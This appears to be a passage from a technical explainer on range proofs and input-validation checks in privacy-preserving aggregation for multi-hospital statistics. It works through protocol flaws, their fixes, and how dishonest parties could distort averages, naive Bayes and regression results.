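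The proof must cover both halves of the ciphertext. Suppose A sends (3*B*, 234*B*) instead of (2*B*, 234*B*). The second half still contains 200, but decryption subtracts 17 × 3*B* and gives 183*B*. A doesn't know the secret key, so it can't choose the size of this error, but in a real system the error would almost certainly make the total unreadable. The range proof that Froelicher and colleagues published for Drynx covers only the second half. To cover the first half as well, A also sends 10*B* in the first step, and the verifier checks that it equals 2 × 2*B* + 6*B*. This shows that both halves use the same *r*.

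A proof should also identify its sender. Otherwise hospital C could copy hospital A's ciphertext and proof and submit them as its own, and A's patients would be counted twice. In Armadillo, Ma and colleagues include the sender's identity and the training round in every hash, so nobody else can reuse a proof.

### Proving a range digit by digit

*Efficient Protocols for Set Membership and Range Proofs* (Camenisch, Chaabouni and shelat, 2008) reduces proving that a number is in range to proving that its digits are. If a party can write its number with *l* digits in base *u*, the number lies between 0 and *u*^*l* − 1. With *u* = 16 and *l* = 2, the largest possible number is 255. Hospital A's count is 200 = 12 × 16 + 8, so its digits are 12 and 8. A must show that each digit is between 0 and 15 without revealing it.

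The verifier prepares for this by signing all 16 digits once. It picks a secret number *w* and publishes *W* = *wB* and, for each digit *d*, the signature

*S*(*d*) = (1 / (*w* + *d*)) *B*

The division is modulo the number of points. Without knowing *w*, nobody can feasibly produce a signature on 16, 17 or any other number the verifier did not sign. So a party that shows it has a signature on its hidden digit also shows that the digit is between 0 and 15.

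Sending the signature *S*(*d*) would reveal the digit *d*, so A multiplies the signature by a random number *v* and sends *V* = *vS*(*d*), which could be any point. With the verifier's secret *w* = 2 and the small curve of 1,009 points, A's message might look like this.

| Digit *d* | *w* + *d* | Signature *S*(*d*) | *v* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 14 | 937*B* | 3 | 793*B* |
| 8 | 10 | 101*B* | 5 | 505*B* |

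For instance, 10 × 101 = 1,010 leaves a remainder of 1, so 101 is 1/10 in this arithmetic.

A now proves that it knows *d* and *v* for each *V*. It uses a pairing *e*, which multiplies the hidden factors of two curve points. Writing the pairing's results additively too, the equation is

*e*(*V*, *W*) = *v* × *e*(*B*, *B*) − *d* × *e*(*V*, *B*)

For the digit 8, the left side has the factor 505 × 2 = 1,010, which is 1 modulo 1,009. The right side has 5 − 8 × 505 = −4,035, which is also 1. The secrets *d* and *v* each appear only once, multiplied by something public, so the three-step proof works as before.

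Finally, A shows that the digits belong to its ciphertext by proving that 234*B* = (8 + 16 × 12)*B* + *rK*. It uses the same random numbers and challenge for the digits here as in the signature proofs, so it cannot prove signatures on one pair of digits and use a different pair in this equation.

### Arbitrary limits

Hospitals will rarely want a limit of exactly 255. Suppose a valid patient count runs from 50 to 250. A then gives two of the digit proofs, one that *m* − 50 lies between 0 and 255 and one that *m* + 5 does. The first allows counts from 50 to 305 and the second from −5 to 250, so only counts from 50 to 250 pass both. A needs no new ciphertext, because anyone can subtract 50*B* from the second half of the existing one or add 5*B* to it. If the hospitals choose limits that span exactly *u*^*l* values, one proof is enough, which halves the work.

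A larger base means fewer digits to prove but more signatures to publish. All parties can reuse the signatures for all their numbers, so the extra signatures matter less for a long vector of counts than for a single number.

Camenisch, shelat and their colleagues estimated proof sizes for an airline customer who proves that their birth date, measured in seconds, falls between 1981 and 1988. Their digit method needed 30,976 bits, compared with 96,768 for a proof of every bit and 48,946 for an older method based on RSA-like assumptions. The 30,976 figure is too low because it relies on a shortcut that requires the number to lie in one of two smaller windows, one at each end of the range. With the chosen base of 57, each window spans only about four months, so customers born in most of the eight years could not give the proof. Two full digit proofs would take about 40,000 bits, which is still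 less than the alternatives the team considered.

### When every node signs the digits

If only one computing node signed the digits, it could sign false ones for hospital A, and A could then prove that any number was within bounds. In Drynx, every node picks its own secret and signs all the digits, and a party must show a signature from every node on each digit. A forger would need every node's secret, so one honest node is enough to keep the proofs sound.

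The algorithm printed in the Drynx paper doesn't achieve this, because of two mistakes beyond the missing check on the first half of the ciphertext. The hash that produces the challenge includes the ciphertext but leaves out *D* and the other values from the first step. A cheating party can therefore compute the challenge first, pick any answers, and calculate first-step values that fit, which lets it "prove" that the number in any ciphertext is within range.

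The other mistake is that the party uses the same *v* to disguise all the nodes' signatures on one digit, which reveals the digit. Suppose a second node has the secret 3. Its signature on the digit 8 is 367*B*, and multiplying by *v* = 5 gives 826*B*. An observer who suspects the digit is 8 pairs the first node's 505*B* with that node's *W* + 8*B*, which gives the factor 505 × 10. Pairing the second node's 826*B* with its own *W* + 8*B* gives 826 × 11. Both factors equal 5 modulo 1,009, because at the correct digit each signature cancels and only *v* remains. For a guess of 7, the results are 509 and 188. The observer can therefore find the digit by trying all 16. Froelicher and colleagues cite Camenisch and colleagues for the proof of zero knowledge, but that proof covers only one signer.

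Both mistakes are easy to fix if the party hashes all its first-step values and uses a different *v* for each node. Hashing all the first-step values also saves space, because the party doesn't have to send them. Verifiers can recalculate them from the answers and check them against the hash. With three nodes and two digits, a repaired proof consists of 16 items of about 32 bytes each, or about 512 bytes in total. For the 1,220 counts in the naive Bayes example, the proofs take up about 625 kilobytes, eight times the size of the ciphertexts.

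### Proving all the bits at once

The oldest general method needs no signatures. The party commits to every bit of its number, proves that each is 0 or 1, and shows that the bits recombine to the number. For each bit, it gives two three-step proofs, one that the bit is 0 and one that it is 1. One proof is genuine and the other is made up, and an observer cannot tell which is which. The challenges in the two proofs must add up to the verifier's challenge, so the party can choose only one of them in advance and cannot make up both proofs. However, the total proof grows in proportion to the number of bits.

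Bulletproofs, a later method, makes this growth logarithmic. When the modulus is prime, *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 only if *b* is 0 or 1. The prover multiplies each bit's equation by a different power of a random challenge and adds the results. If any equation is false, the sum is almost certainly not zero. The sum is an inner product of two hidden vectors, meaning that matching entries are multiplied and the products added.

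To prove an inner product, the prover repeatedly folds both vectors in half. For example, the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 5) have the inner product 3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11. The prover first commits to the two cross products, 3 × 5 = 15 and 1 × 2 = 2. The verifier then picks a random number, say 2. The first vector folds to 2 × 3 + 1/2 = 6.5 and the second to 2/2 + 2 × 5 = 11. Their product is 71.5, which equals 11 + 4 × 15 + 2/4. The verifier can check this relation on the commitments. Each fold halves the length of the vectors and adds only two points to the proof.

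The folding steps for vectors of length *L* therefore take 2 log₂ *L* points, as Ma and colleagues note. Hospital A's 1,220 eight-bit counts total 9,760 bits, which A would pad to 16,384, or 2¹⁴. The folding then takes 28 points, less than a kilobyte, compared with 625 kilobytes for the digit proofs. The prover and the verifier still do work in proportion to the number of bits, but for a vector of this length it takes only seconds. Bulletproofs also needs neither pairings nor signed digits, so no node holds a secret that would let it forge proofs.

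### Paillier ciphertexts

Range proofs for Paillier are harder. The efficient ones have slack, meaning they prove a much looser limit than honest parties obey. In the common version that Camenisch and colleagues describe, the verifier checks that the party's answer is not too large. The answer is the secret multiplied by the challenge, plus a random number large enough to hide the secret. With a 128-bit challenge and 80 further bits to hide the secret, a party whose count is below 500 would prove only that it is below 500 × 2²⁰⁸, which is useless as a limit on a number of patients.

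The bit method gives exact limits, but it takes more than 16,384 bits of proof per bit of data when *N* has 2,048 bits. *Efficient Zero-Knowledge Arguments For Paillier Cryptosystem* (Gong, Lau and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to prove many ciphertexts together. The method must also rule out false solutions to *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, which exist when the modulus is not prime. In the earlier example of *N*² = 1,225, the number 50 passes the test because 50 × 49 = 2,450 is twice 1,225. In a real system the false solutions are always large, so the verifier asks for the sum of a random selection of the supposed bits, slightly blurred to protect them, and rejects the proof if the sum is large.

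Their published figures for proving that 800 numbers each have at most 256 bits work out as follows.

| | 800 separate proofs | One batch proof |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 100 megabytes | 3.8 megabytes |
| Time to prove | 3 minutes | 10 hours |
| Time to check | 2.7 minutes | 3.3 minutes |

Unlike the separate proofs in this comparison, the batch proof has no slack, but ten hours is a long time to spend on making a message smaller. Gong and colleagues recommend their system for more than 100 ciphertexts. A hospital that packs 50 numbers into each ciphertext needs only 25 ciphertexts for its counts and 6 for its regression sums, so it would gain little from batching.

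### Checking secret shares instead of ciphertexts

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh's Prio system avoids homomorphic encryption. Each client splits its number into random-looking shares, one per server. With two servers, 24 might become 710 and −686. Each server adds up the shares it receives, and the sum of the servers' results is the total of the clients' numbers. Nobody can read a client's number unless all the servers collude, which is the same trust assumption as with a collective key.

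*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) specifies a modern version called Prio3. The document comes from a research group attached to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. Draft 22, of 14 August 2026, was still labelled a work in progress and was intended as an informational document.

Prio3 can enforce any maximum by adjusting the weight of the last bit. Suppose hospital B may contribute at most 500 patients. Nine ordinary bits would allow numbers up to 511, so Prio3 gives the first eight bits their usual weights, from 1 to 128, and the ninth a weight of 245. The weights add up to 500, so no combination of bits can exceed the limit. To submit 400, B sets the ninth bit and writes the remaining 155 with the other eight. Some numbers can be written in two ways, which is harmless. Before draft 18, the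 method needed twice as many bits. The hospitals could use the same weights with Bulletproofs, and would then need one proof per number instead of two.

The servers must still check that every supposed bit is 0 or 1, although each server holds only random-looking shares. They do this with polynomials, described here in simplified form. Suppose the bits are 1 and 0. The client picks a random number, say 4, and finds the polynomial that equals 4 at 0, 1 at 1 and 0 at 2, which is *f*(*x*) = (*x* − 2)². It also computes *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)² − *f*(*x*), which is zero at 1 and 2 because *f*(1) and *f*(2) are bits. The client sends the servers shares of the bits, of the random number and of *g*.

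The servers pick a random point, such as *x* = 5, evaluate their shares there, and combine the results to get *f*(5) = 9 and *g*(5) = 72. They accept because 9² − 9 = 72 and *g* is zero at 1 and 2. If the first "bit" were 3, the true *g* would equal 6 at 1. The client would have to send a false *g* that is zero there, which could agree with *f*² − *f* at no more than four points. Prio3 chooses the test point from a field with about 2⁶⁴ elements or more, so the client would have almost no chance of passing. The value *f*(5) reveals nothing about the bits because it also depends on the random number 4.

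The proof for 1,220 nine-bit counts has fewer than 500 field elements, or about 7 kilobytes, though the shares of the 10,980 bits take more space. Barnes and colleagues list linear regression among the statistics that such systems can compute.

Prio's main weakness compared with proofs on ciphertexts is that, as Froelicher and colleagues note, it guarantees correct results only if all the servers follow the protocol. A dishonest server can announce a false share of *f*(5) or *g*(5) that makes a colluding hospital's bad input pass. By contrast, anyone can check a published proof about a ciphertext, including an auditor who took no part in the computation.

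### A check without zero-knowledge proofs

In *Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Probabilistic Range Validation*, Dekker and Erkin (2021) tried to spare small devices such as smart meters the work of producing proofs. Their aggregator puts the users into overlapping groups and learns the sum of each group. For example, it can arrange 16 users in a four-by-four grid, where each row and each column is a group. If valid values run from 0 to 100, four valid values cannot add up to more than 400. When the sums of one row and one column both exceed 400, the aggregator flags the user who belongs to both.

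The check misses values that are only moderately over the limit. If the other users in a row report about 50 each, a user who reports 200 brings the total to 350, which is still within the row's limit. Detection is certain only when the false value is around four times the limit for a single user. Someone who keeps cheating may be caught after several rounds, but the hospitals submit their sums only once, so repetition would not help them. Two cheats in different rows and columns can also make two innocent users look guilty, because the flagged rows and columns cross at four places. Dekker and Erkin rule out false accusations only when each user belongs to more groups than there are cheats.

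More seriously, the protocol can reveal users' values to the aggregator. Each user adds a random mask *s* to the value *m* and sends *m* + *s* and *g*ˢ, where *g* is a public number. To check that the same value went to every group, the aggregator computes *g* to the power *m* + *s* and divides by *g*ˢ, which gives *g*ᵐ. If *m* lies between 0 and 100, the aggregator can find it by trying all 101 possibilities. It then knows who is out of range without needing the groups. Adding fresh randomness to the commitments would hide *m*, but users would then have to prove that their commitments contain equal values, which requires the zero-knowledge proofs that the protocol was meant to avoid.

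### Many devices and one server

RoFL, ACORN and Armadillo are built for thousands of phones or laptops that send vectors with many entries to one server. All three can limit the size of each entry and the vector's Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Ma and colleagues report that the three differ in what happens when a device cheats.

| System | Rounds of messages | If a device cheats |
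|---|---|---|
| RoFL | 6 | The server has to abort |
| ACORN-detect | 7 | The server has to abort |
| ACORN-robust | 9 to 13 for 500 to 2,000 devices | The server removes its input |
| Armadillo | 3 | The server removes its input |

The number of rounds matters because some phones miss the deadline in each one. In a simulation with 1,000 devices and a 12-second wait per round, a three-round protocol that tolerated a 10% loss finished, but a nine-round protocol with the same tolerance failed. The number of rounds would matter much less for a few hospitals with reliable servers.

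Armadillo's proofs use squares instead of digits. Every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, so a party can prove that *x* lies between −*L* and *L* by writing *L*² − *x*² as such a sum. For *L* = 10 and *x* = 7, the difference is 51 = 7² + 1² + 1² + 0². For *x* = 11, it is −21, which is not a sum of squares. But modulo a large prime, −21 is equivalent to a large positive number, which can be a sum of squares. The party must therefore also prove that all the numbers involved are too small to wrap around the modulus. An efficient proof that guarantees only a looser bound is enough for this, because the modulus is much larger than these numbers. A refinement reduces the four squares to three, and the number of squares stays the same however large the limit is.

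Armadillo encrypts with a lattice scheme, so each device must also prove that its ciphertext is well formed and its noise is small. For about 1,000 entries, the proofs took roughly one second on one thread of an Apple M4 processor, and the device sent 166 kilobytes. Proving a bound on the high digits of the noise took 0.39 seconds, slightly longer than proving a bound on the entries. For about 16,000 entries, the proofs took 15 seconds and the device sent 660 kilobytes. The server took 3 to 15 milliseconds to process each additional device.

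### Can these systems withstand a malicious server?

RoFL and ACORN-detect claim to protect the devices' data even from a malicious server. Ma and colleagues object that neither has a formal proof of this for the version with input checks, and that the usual kind of proof cannot work for that version.

Such a privacy proof describes a simulator, an imaginary program that produces everything the server sees without knowing the devices' data. If the server cannot tell the simulator's output from the real messages, it learned nothing. A malicious server can decide which devices to count as missing after seeing their masked vectors, so the simulator must send those vectors first and make them fit the right total later. In earlier systems, the simulator could do this because devices derived their masks from a hash function, whose output it was allowed to change afterwards. With input checks, however,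 each device has already committed to its mask and proved that it computed the mask correctly. Changing the hash output would then require opening the commitment to a different number, which a commitment is designed to prevent.

The objection identifies a missing proof but gives no attack on RoFL or ACORN. A simulator with a trapdoor for changing commitments might still work, and Ma and colleagues say that secure protocols of this kind may exist. Armadillo assumes a semi-honest server. A malicious server could attach a false commitment to an honest device's encrypted key share, and the helper device that received it would complain and disclose the share as evidence.

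### Proofs for lattice ciphertexts

Armadillo shows that elliptic-curve proofs can work with lattice encryption, the combination suggested in the last section for data that must stay secret for decades. It sets the lattice modulus to the number of points in the elliptic-curve group, a 253-bit prime, so that both systems use the same arithmetic. The drawback is that each entry takes 32 bytes of ciphertext. Armadillo does not provide long-term secrecy, however, because the devices encrypt shares of their lattice keys with an elliptic-curve scheme before sending them to the helpers. An attacker who recorded the traffic and later learned to compute discrete logarithms could decrypt the shares, rebuild the keys and read the vectors. A hospital version would have to protect those shares with lattice encryption too.

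Other designs also use lattices for the proofs. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a protocol called LZKSA, in which each participant commits to its model update with a Ring-LWE scheme. The participant then proves that it used the correct key, that the update's entries and overall length are within limits, and that the update points in roughly an expected direction. Liu and colleagues say that this has substantially lower overhead than general-purpose proofs such as Bulletproofs. The hospitals could use the proof that entries are within limits, but the direction check suits repeated model updates better than sums of counts, which have no agreed direction to compare with.

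## How far one party can move the model

Range proofs limit each number a party submits, but the hospitals mainly care how far a dishonest party can move the finished model. Averages, probabilities and regression weights all come from dividing some totals by others, so a party can distort them by submitting numbers that are each within bounds but inconsistent with each other.

### A heart rate without a patient

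Froelicher and colleagues measured how well range proofs protect an average in Drynx, using data from 8,922 patients with high blood pressure. Each patient was a separate party and submitted two encrypted numbers, a heart rate between 40 and 100 beats per minute and a record count of 0 or 1. The querier divided the total heart rate by the total count. The honest patients' heart rates averaged 70. When 1% of the patients colluded, they could cause an error of at most 1.44%, or about one beat per minute.

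The published figure can be reproduced with 99 honest patients whose heart rates average 70 and one dishonest patient who reports a heart rate of 100 and a count of 0. The total rises by 100 but the divisor stays at 99, so the mean becomes 7,030 / 99 = 71.01. Both reported numbers pass their range proofs, although no real record could produce the pair. If the dishonest patient reported a count of 1 instead, the mean would be (99 × 70 + 100) / 100 = 70.3, an error of 0.43%.

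Tightening the range would hardly help. With limits of 60 and 80, a dishonest patient with a count of 1 could raise the mean by only 0.1, but one with a count of 0 could still raise it by 0.8.

An error of one beat per minute is larger than the sampling uncertainty in the honest mean. Heart rates between 40 and 100 that average 70 have a standard deviation of at most 30, so with 8,922 patients the 95% confidence interval extends at most 0.62 beats either way. Froelicher and colleagues say the error lies within this interval, but they give the interval as 6 beats either way, which is too wide for this many patients.

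The remedy is to tie the two numbers together. If *h* is the submitted heart rate and *c* the count, the party should prove that

40*c* ≤ *h* ≤ 100*c*

Anyone can compute encryptions of *h* − 40*c* and 100*c* − *h* from the two ciphertexts, so the party only has to prove that both results are non-negative and small. If the count is 0, the heart rate must then also be 0. This test therefore accepts two zeros, which Drynx allows a party to submit to decline a query secretly. The original test would reject them because a heart rate of 0 is not between 40 and 100.

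The same rule works for a hospital that submits a sum over many patients. In the example from the first section, ages run from 0 to 120 and hospital B may contribute at most 500 patients, so its sum can be at most 60,000. Hospitals A and C have 250 patients with a combined age of 13,100. If B submits 60,000 with a patient count of 0, the average age is 292. If B must link its sum to its count, the worst it can do is invent 500 patients aged 120, which gives an average of 97.5.

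That is still a large error. In general, if the honest parties have *N* records with a mean of *m*, a party with a record cap of *M* and an upper limit of *u* can raise the mean by at most

*M*(*u* − *m*) / (*N* + *M*)

The record cap therefore matters as much as the range. A cap of 100 would keep the average age below 72, but B could then contribute only 100 of its 500 real patients. Froelicher and colleagues leave these limits to the querier, who has to set them from general knowledge of the attributes and what is known about the size of each party's database.

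### False counts in naive Bayes

In the three-hospital example, the probability that a feverish patient has flu was 80/110, or 0.727. Without hospital C, hospitals A and B would have found 39/61, or 0.639. Suppose C, which may contribute at most 100 patients, reports 100 feverish patients without flu. The totals become 39 feverish patients with flu and 122 without, and the probability falls to 39/161, or 0.242. If C instead reports 100 feverish patients with flu, the probability rises to 139/161, or 0.863.

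C can do more damage if nobody checks that its counts agree. Suppose it reports having no patients without flu, but also reports 100 patients with neither flu nor fever. Every entry is still between 0 and 100. The combined counts are then 150 patients without flu and 228 with neither flu nor fever, so the estimated probability that a patient without flu has no fever is 228/150, or 1.52. As in the heart-rate example, C adds to the numerator without changing the denominator.

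Two linear checks prevent this. The earlier one tests that each feature's counts add up to the class count, and a new one tests that the class counts together stay within the record cap. Non-negative whole counts that pass both checks always match some possible list of patients. The list for one class can be built by giving each feature a column in which every value appears as many times as its count. Each column's length equals the class count, so each row can serve as one invented patient. A party that passes the checks can therefore do no more than it could by inventing records within the cap.

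The checks take little work with additively homomorphic encryption. For each class and feature, the nodes add the ciphertexts for the feature values and subtract the one for the class count, and the party proves that the result encrypts zero. With 20 diagnoses and twelve tests, this takes 240 short proofs. The hospitals can avoid these proofs by leaving out one count per class and feature, which the nodes compute by subtraction. Each hospital would send 980 ciphertexts instead of 1,220, but it would still need range proofs for all 1,220 counts, including those it left out.

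*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) applies the same idea to a client with a single record. To report one of several possible values, the client submits a list with a 1 in the chosen position and 0 elsewhere. The servers check that every entry is 0 or 1 and that the entries add up to 1. Without the second check, a client could report every value at once.

A party whose counts are consistent can still distort some predictions, because a few invented patients can multiply the small count of a rare test result. Suppose 2 of 1,000 patients with a certain diagnosis had some rare result. A party that invents 100 more such patients, all with the result, raises the result's estimated probability for that diagnosis from 0.2% to 9.3%, or 46-fold. If it gives all the invented patients three equally rare results, naive Bayes multiplies the three increases, and the diagnosis's score rises almost 100,000-fold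 for a real patient with all three. The querier can see from the totals which counts are small compared with the record cap and treat predictions that rely on them with caution.

### False sums in linear regression

Regression weights respond to false sums in a less obvious way. Let *A* and *b* be the honest parties' Gram matrix and cross-product vector, with any ridge penalty already included in *A*. The honest weights θ satisfy *A*θ = *b*. A dishonest party contributes Δ*A* and Δ*b*, so the published weights θ′ satisfy

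(*A* + Δ*A*)θ′ = *b* + Δ*b*

Subtracting (*A* + Δ*A*)θ = *b* + Δ*A*θ from this gives

(*A* + Δ*A*)(θ′ − θ) = Δ*b* − Δ*A*θ

The right-hand side measures how badly the party's sums fit the honest model. If its records followed that model exactly, Δ*b* would equal Δ*A*θ and the weights would not move. How far a given misfit moves the weights depends on the matrix on the left. If its smallest eigenvalue *s* is positive, then

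‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ ‖Δ*b* − Δ*A*θ‖ / *s*

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. Range proofs limit the numerator, but *s* also depends on Δ*A*. A party that can push *s* close to zero can move the weights a long way with small numbers.

In an invented example, the honest parties have data on 100 patients with two features, each either 1 or −1. The features agree in 95 patients and differ in 5, and the target is the sum of the two features. This gives *A* = [[100, 90], [90, 100]] and *b* = (190, 190), so both weights are 1. The eigenvalues of *A* are 190 and 10. The second is small because only the five patients whose features differ help distinguish the effects of the two features.

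The dishonest party may contribute at most ten patients. Range proofs therefore keep the diagonal entries of Δ*A* between 0 and 10, the off-diagonal entry between −10 and 10, and the entries of Δ*b* between −20 and 20. The party submits 0 on the diagonal, 9 off the diagonal, and (5, −5) for Δ*b*. The querier then has to solve

100θ₁ + 99θ₂ = 195
99θ₁ + 100θ₂ = 185

Subtracting one equation from the other gives θ₁ − θ₂ = 10, and adding them gives θ₁ + θ₂ = 380/199, so the weights are about 5.95 and −4.05 instead of 1 and 1. The smallest eigenvalue drops from 10 to 1. If the party had submitted 10 instead of 9, the equations would have had no solution.

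Ten invented patients could do much less damage than the false matrix. The most harmful choice, ten patients with the features 1 and −1 and a target of 2, moves the weights to 1.67 and 0.33. The false matrix can do more because no set of patients could produce it. The zeros on its diagonal mean that the squares of each feature sum to zero, so both features must be zero for every patient, and their products cannot sum to 9.

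### What a ridge penalty can do

A ridge penalty adds λ to every eigenvalue of *A* and so keeps *s* away from zero. With λ = 20, the honest weights in the example are 0.90 and 0.90, and the same attack moves them only to 1.11 and 0.63. But the party can still move them to 1.86 and −0.14 if it adapts by using its full limits, adding 10 to the off-diagonal entries and setting Δ*b* to (20, −20).

The penalty must be large to guarantee that the system has a solution whatever a party submits. Suppose there are *d* features scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and a party may contribute *M* records. The entries of Δ*A* can then be as large as *M*, and its smallest eigenvalue can be no lower than −*dM*, so a penalty above *dM* is enough. For 20 features plus the constant and a cap of 500 patients, *dM* is 10,500. With the three hospitals' 750 patients, no diagonal entry of *A* can exceed 750, so such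 a penalty would shrink most of the weights almost to nothing. Ridge penalties can stabilize a model against noise in the data, but the hospitals need a stricter check on the matrices themselves.

### Proving that a matrix could come from records

If Δ*A* is the Gram matrix of the party's records, then for any vector *v*, *v*ᵀΔ*Av* is the sum of (*v*ᵀ*x*)² over those records, which cannot be negative. A matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite. The false matrix in the example is not positive semidefinite, because *v* = (1, −1) gives −18.

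Adding a positive semidefinite matrix never lowers the smallest eigenvalue. *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) uses this fact to track the smallest eigenvalue as records arrive one at a time. For the hospitals, dishonest parties therefore cannot push *s* in the bound above below the smallest eigenvalue of the honest parties' own matrix.

For a fixed *v*, the test value *v*ᵀΔ*Av* is linear in the entries of Δ*A*, so the nodes can compute its encryption and ask for a range proof. Tests using vectors with two non-zero entries, each 1 or −1, require that twice the absolute value of each off-diagonal entry not exceed the sum of the two matching diagonal entries. This takes 420 range proofs for 21 features and rejects the false matrix in the example.

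Scaling the features and the target to lie between 0 and 1 allows more checks of this kind. *Refined Differentially Private Linear Regression via Extension of a Free Lunch Result* (2026) splits each record into the terms *x*², *x* − *x*² and 1 − *x*, which always add up to 1, and does the same with *xy*, (1 − *x*)*y* and 1 − *y*. It does this to add privacy noise more efficiently, but because none of the six terms can be negative, the hospitals could also use them to check that Σ*x*² ≤ Σ*x* ≤ *n* and Σ*xy* ≤ Σ*y* ≤ *n*.

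No short list of linear checks catches every false matrix. For example, a three-feature matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else passes the pairwise rule, but no data could produce it, because each feature would have to be the exact opposite of both others. The matrix fails the check with *v* = (1, 1, 1), which gives −3.

A party can fully prove that Δ*A* is positive semidefinite by committing to a triangular matrix *L* and proving that Δ*A* = *LL*ᵀ. Any matrix of this form is positive semidefinite, because *v*ᵀ*LL*ᵀ*v* is the squared length of *L*ᵀ*v*. *Helen* (Zheng, Popa and colleagues, 2019) likewise has each party commit to small factors of its data summaries and prove their properties. Fixed-point rounding makes *LL*ᵀ differ slightly from the true Gram matrix, but the party can submit *LL*ᵀ and accept the error.

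The proof must also cover the target. Otherwise the party in the example could submit a Δ*A* of zeros, which is positive semidefinite, with (20, −20) for Δ*b*, and move the weights to 3 and −1. The hospitals therefore treat the target as one more column, which adds Δ*b* and Σ*y*² to the matrix. If the enlarged matrix is positive semidefinite and Δ*A* is zero, Δ*b* must be zero too. With 20 features, the constant and the target, *L* has 253 entries and the party must prove 2,024 multiplications, however many patients it has.

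The party can still move the weights slightly further than ten permitted patients could. No target may exceed 2, but the party could submit sums that match five patients with the features 1 and −1 and a target of 2.83. Their Σ*y*² is 40, the same as for ten patients with a target of 2, so the sums pass the range proof and move the weights to 1.71 and 0.29. Preventing this requires a proof about each patient's record.

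### Checking every record

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh designed such a check for clients that each hold one record. For a regression with one feature, the client submits *x*, *x*², *y* and *xy*, along with the bits of *x* and *y*. The servers use the bits to check that *x* and *y* are within range, and they check that the other two entries are the correct square and product. A client can still submit a false *x* and *y*, but it can't submit values that no in-range record would produce.

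With more features, the client must include the product of every pair of features. For twelve features of 14 bits each and a 14-bit target, the servers check 182 bits and 90 products. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh measured how many submissions per second five servers on two continents could process.

| Features | One server, no privacy | Privacy without checks | Privacy with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
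| 2 | 14,688 | 2,687 | 2,608 |
| 6 | 14,773 | 2,600 | 2,048 |
| 12 | 15,189 | 2,547 | 1,312 |

The checks barely reduce speed with two features and roughly halve it with twelve. Most of the overall slowdown comes from dividing the data among several servers. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh estimate that using conventional zero-knowledge proofs for the same protection would slow the system by a factor of 100 to 200.

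A hospital could use this method by submitting each patient's data separately. At the speed measured for twelve features, the servers would need about 4 seconds for the 5,700 patients in the warfarin study and about two hours for 10 million patients. The hospital could no longer send just one set of sums for all its patients, and it would have to trust all the servers to carry out the checks honestly.

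Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call a system robust if malicious clients can affect the result only by misreporting their own values. Product checks make regression robust in this sense, and the linear checks on counts do the same for naive Bayes. But least squares gives a single misreported value a lot of weight.

### Regression that resists false records

In the earlier example, the line fitted to the five patients' doses was 0.6 + 1.8*x*, where *x* is weight above 50 kg in tens of kilograms. If hospital B changes the dose of its 100 kg patient from 9 mg to 0, the record is still within any reasonable bounds, but the slope drops from 1.8 to 0 and the model predicts 4.2 mg for everyone.

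Robust regression is designed to reduce the effect of such records. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) proposes an algorithm called TRIM, which fits the model to a subset of the records, finds the records closest to the fitted line, and refits to those. It repeats these steps until the subset stops changing, usually within a few dozen rounds.

TRIM's result can depend on the subset it starts with. If it starts with every patient except the one with the false dose, it finds a slope of 2.1. The false dose lies 10.5 mg below this line, so TRIM continues to leave it out. But in a model fitted to all five patients, the honest 90 kg patient is furthest from the line, taking 4.8 mg more than predicted. If TRIM drops that patient, the slope becomes −0.69, the honest dose lies even further from the line, and the false one stays in. The first fit has a squared error of 2.7, compared with 13.9 for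 the second, so running TRIM from several starting subsets and keeping the fit with the smallest error would exclude the false dose here.

TRIM also needs the number of records to drop as an input. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested it with assumed shares of false records from 0 to 10% and found that the result depends heavily on that assumption. If the assumed share is too low, some false records remain, and if it is too high, TRIM discards good data. Either mistake can increase the error on new data.

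Another approach keeps all the records but limits each one's influence on the fitted line. In least squares, a record's influence grows in proportion to its distance from the line. With the Huber loss, it stops growing once that distance passes a threshold. *Adapting to Noise Tails in Private Linear Regression* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the Huber loss with differential privacy. A lower threshold protects better against extreme values and requires less privacy noise, but it can bias the weights if the errors are lopsided.

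With these methods, the hospitals would lose the main advantage of least squares, which is that it needs only one set of sums. TRIM has to compare every record with the current line. Chang and colleagues fit the Huber model in repeated steps, each adding up a capped contribution from every record. The hospitals could encrypt and add those contributions, but they would need a new joint decryption for each step. They could instead run the whole algorithm on hidden numbers, but that would take a lot of computation.

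*TRIP* ("Thresholding in Regression with Input Privacy"; Oikonomou and Sotiraki, 2026) reduces that overhead by combining secure computation with robust statistics and differential privacy. Thresholding in robust regression generally means discounting targets that lie more than a set distance from the fitted line. On artificial data, TRIP recovered the weights that had generated the data. On real datasets, its model stayed close to the one that ordinary least squares fits to clean data, even when up to 40% of the targets were false. Compared with a baseline that used only secure computation, it ran 10 times faster in the smallest test and up to 250 times faster on a million records.

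The 40% figure applies to false targets. A dishonest hospital can also invent the features, and an invented patient with an extreme weight shifts the fitted line more than one with an average weight. Theoretical work also commonly assumes that only the targets are corrupted. *Label Robust and Differentially Private Linear Regression*, by Liu, Jain and colleagues, presents a provably efficient private method for data in which an adversary has changed some of the targets.

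Hospitals can also look for tampering in their own tables before they compute any sums. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (2025) derives how a pattern planted in many records shifts the regression weights and proposes a test for unusual patterns in the raw data. The test would help an honest hospital whose records an outsider has altered, but a dishonest hospital would skip it or ignore the result.

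### Plausible lies

None of these methods can detect a moderate lie. Suppose hospital C relabels five of its feverish flu patients as not having flu. It now reports 45 flu patients, 36 of them with fever, and 55 others, 13 of them with fever. These counts are consistent and within every limit, and 80% of the reported flu patients have fever, the same as at hospital A. But the model's probability of flu given fever falls from 0.727 to 0.682.

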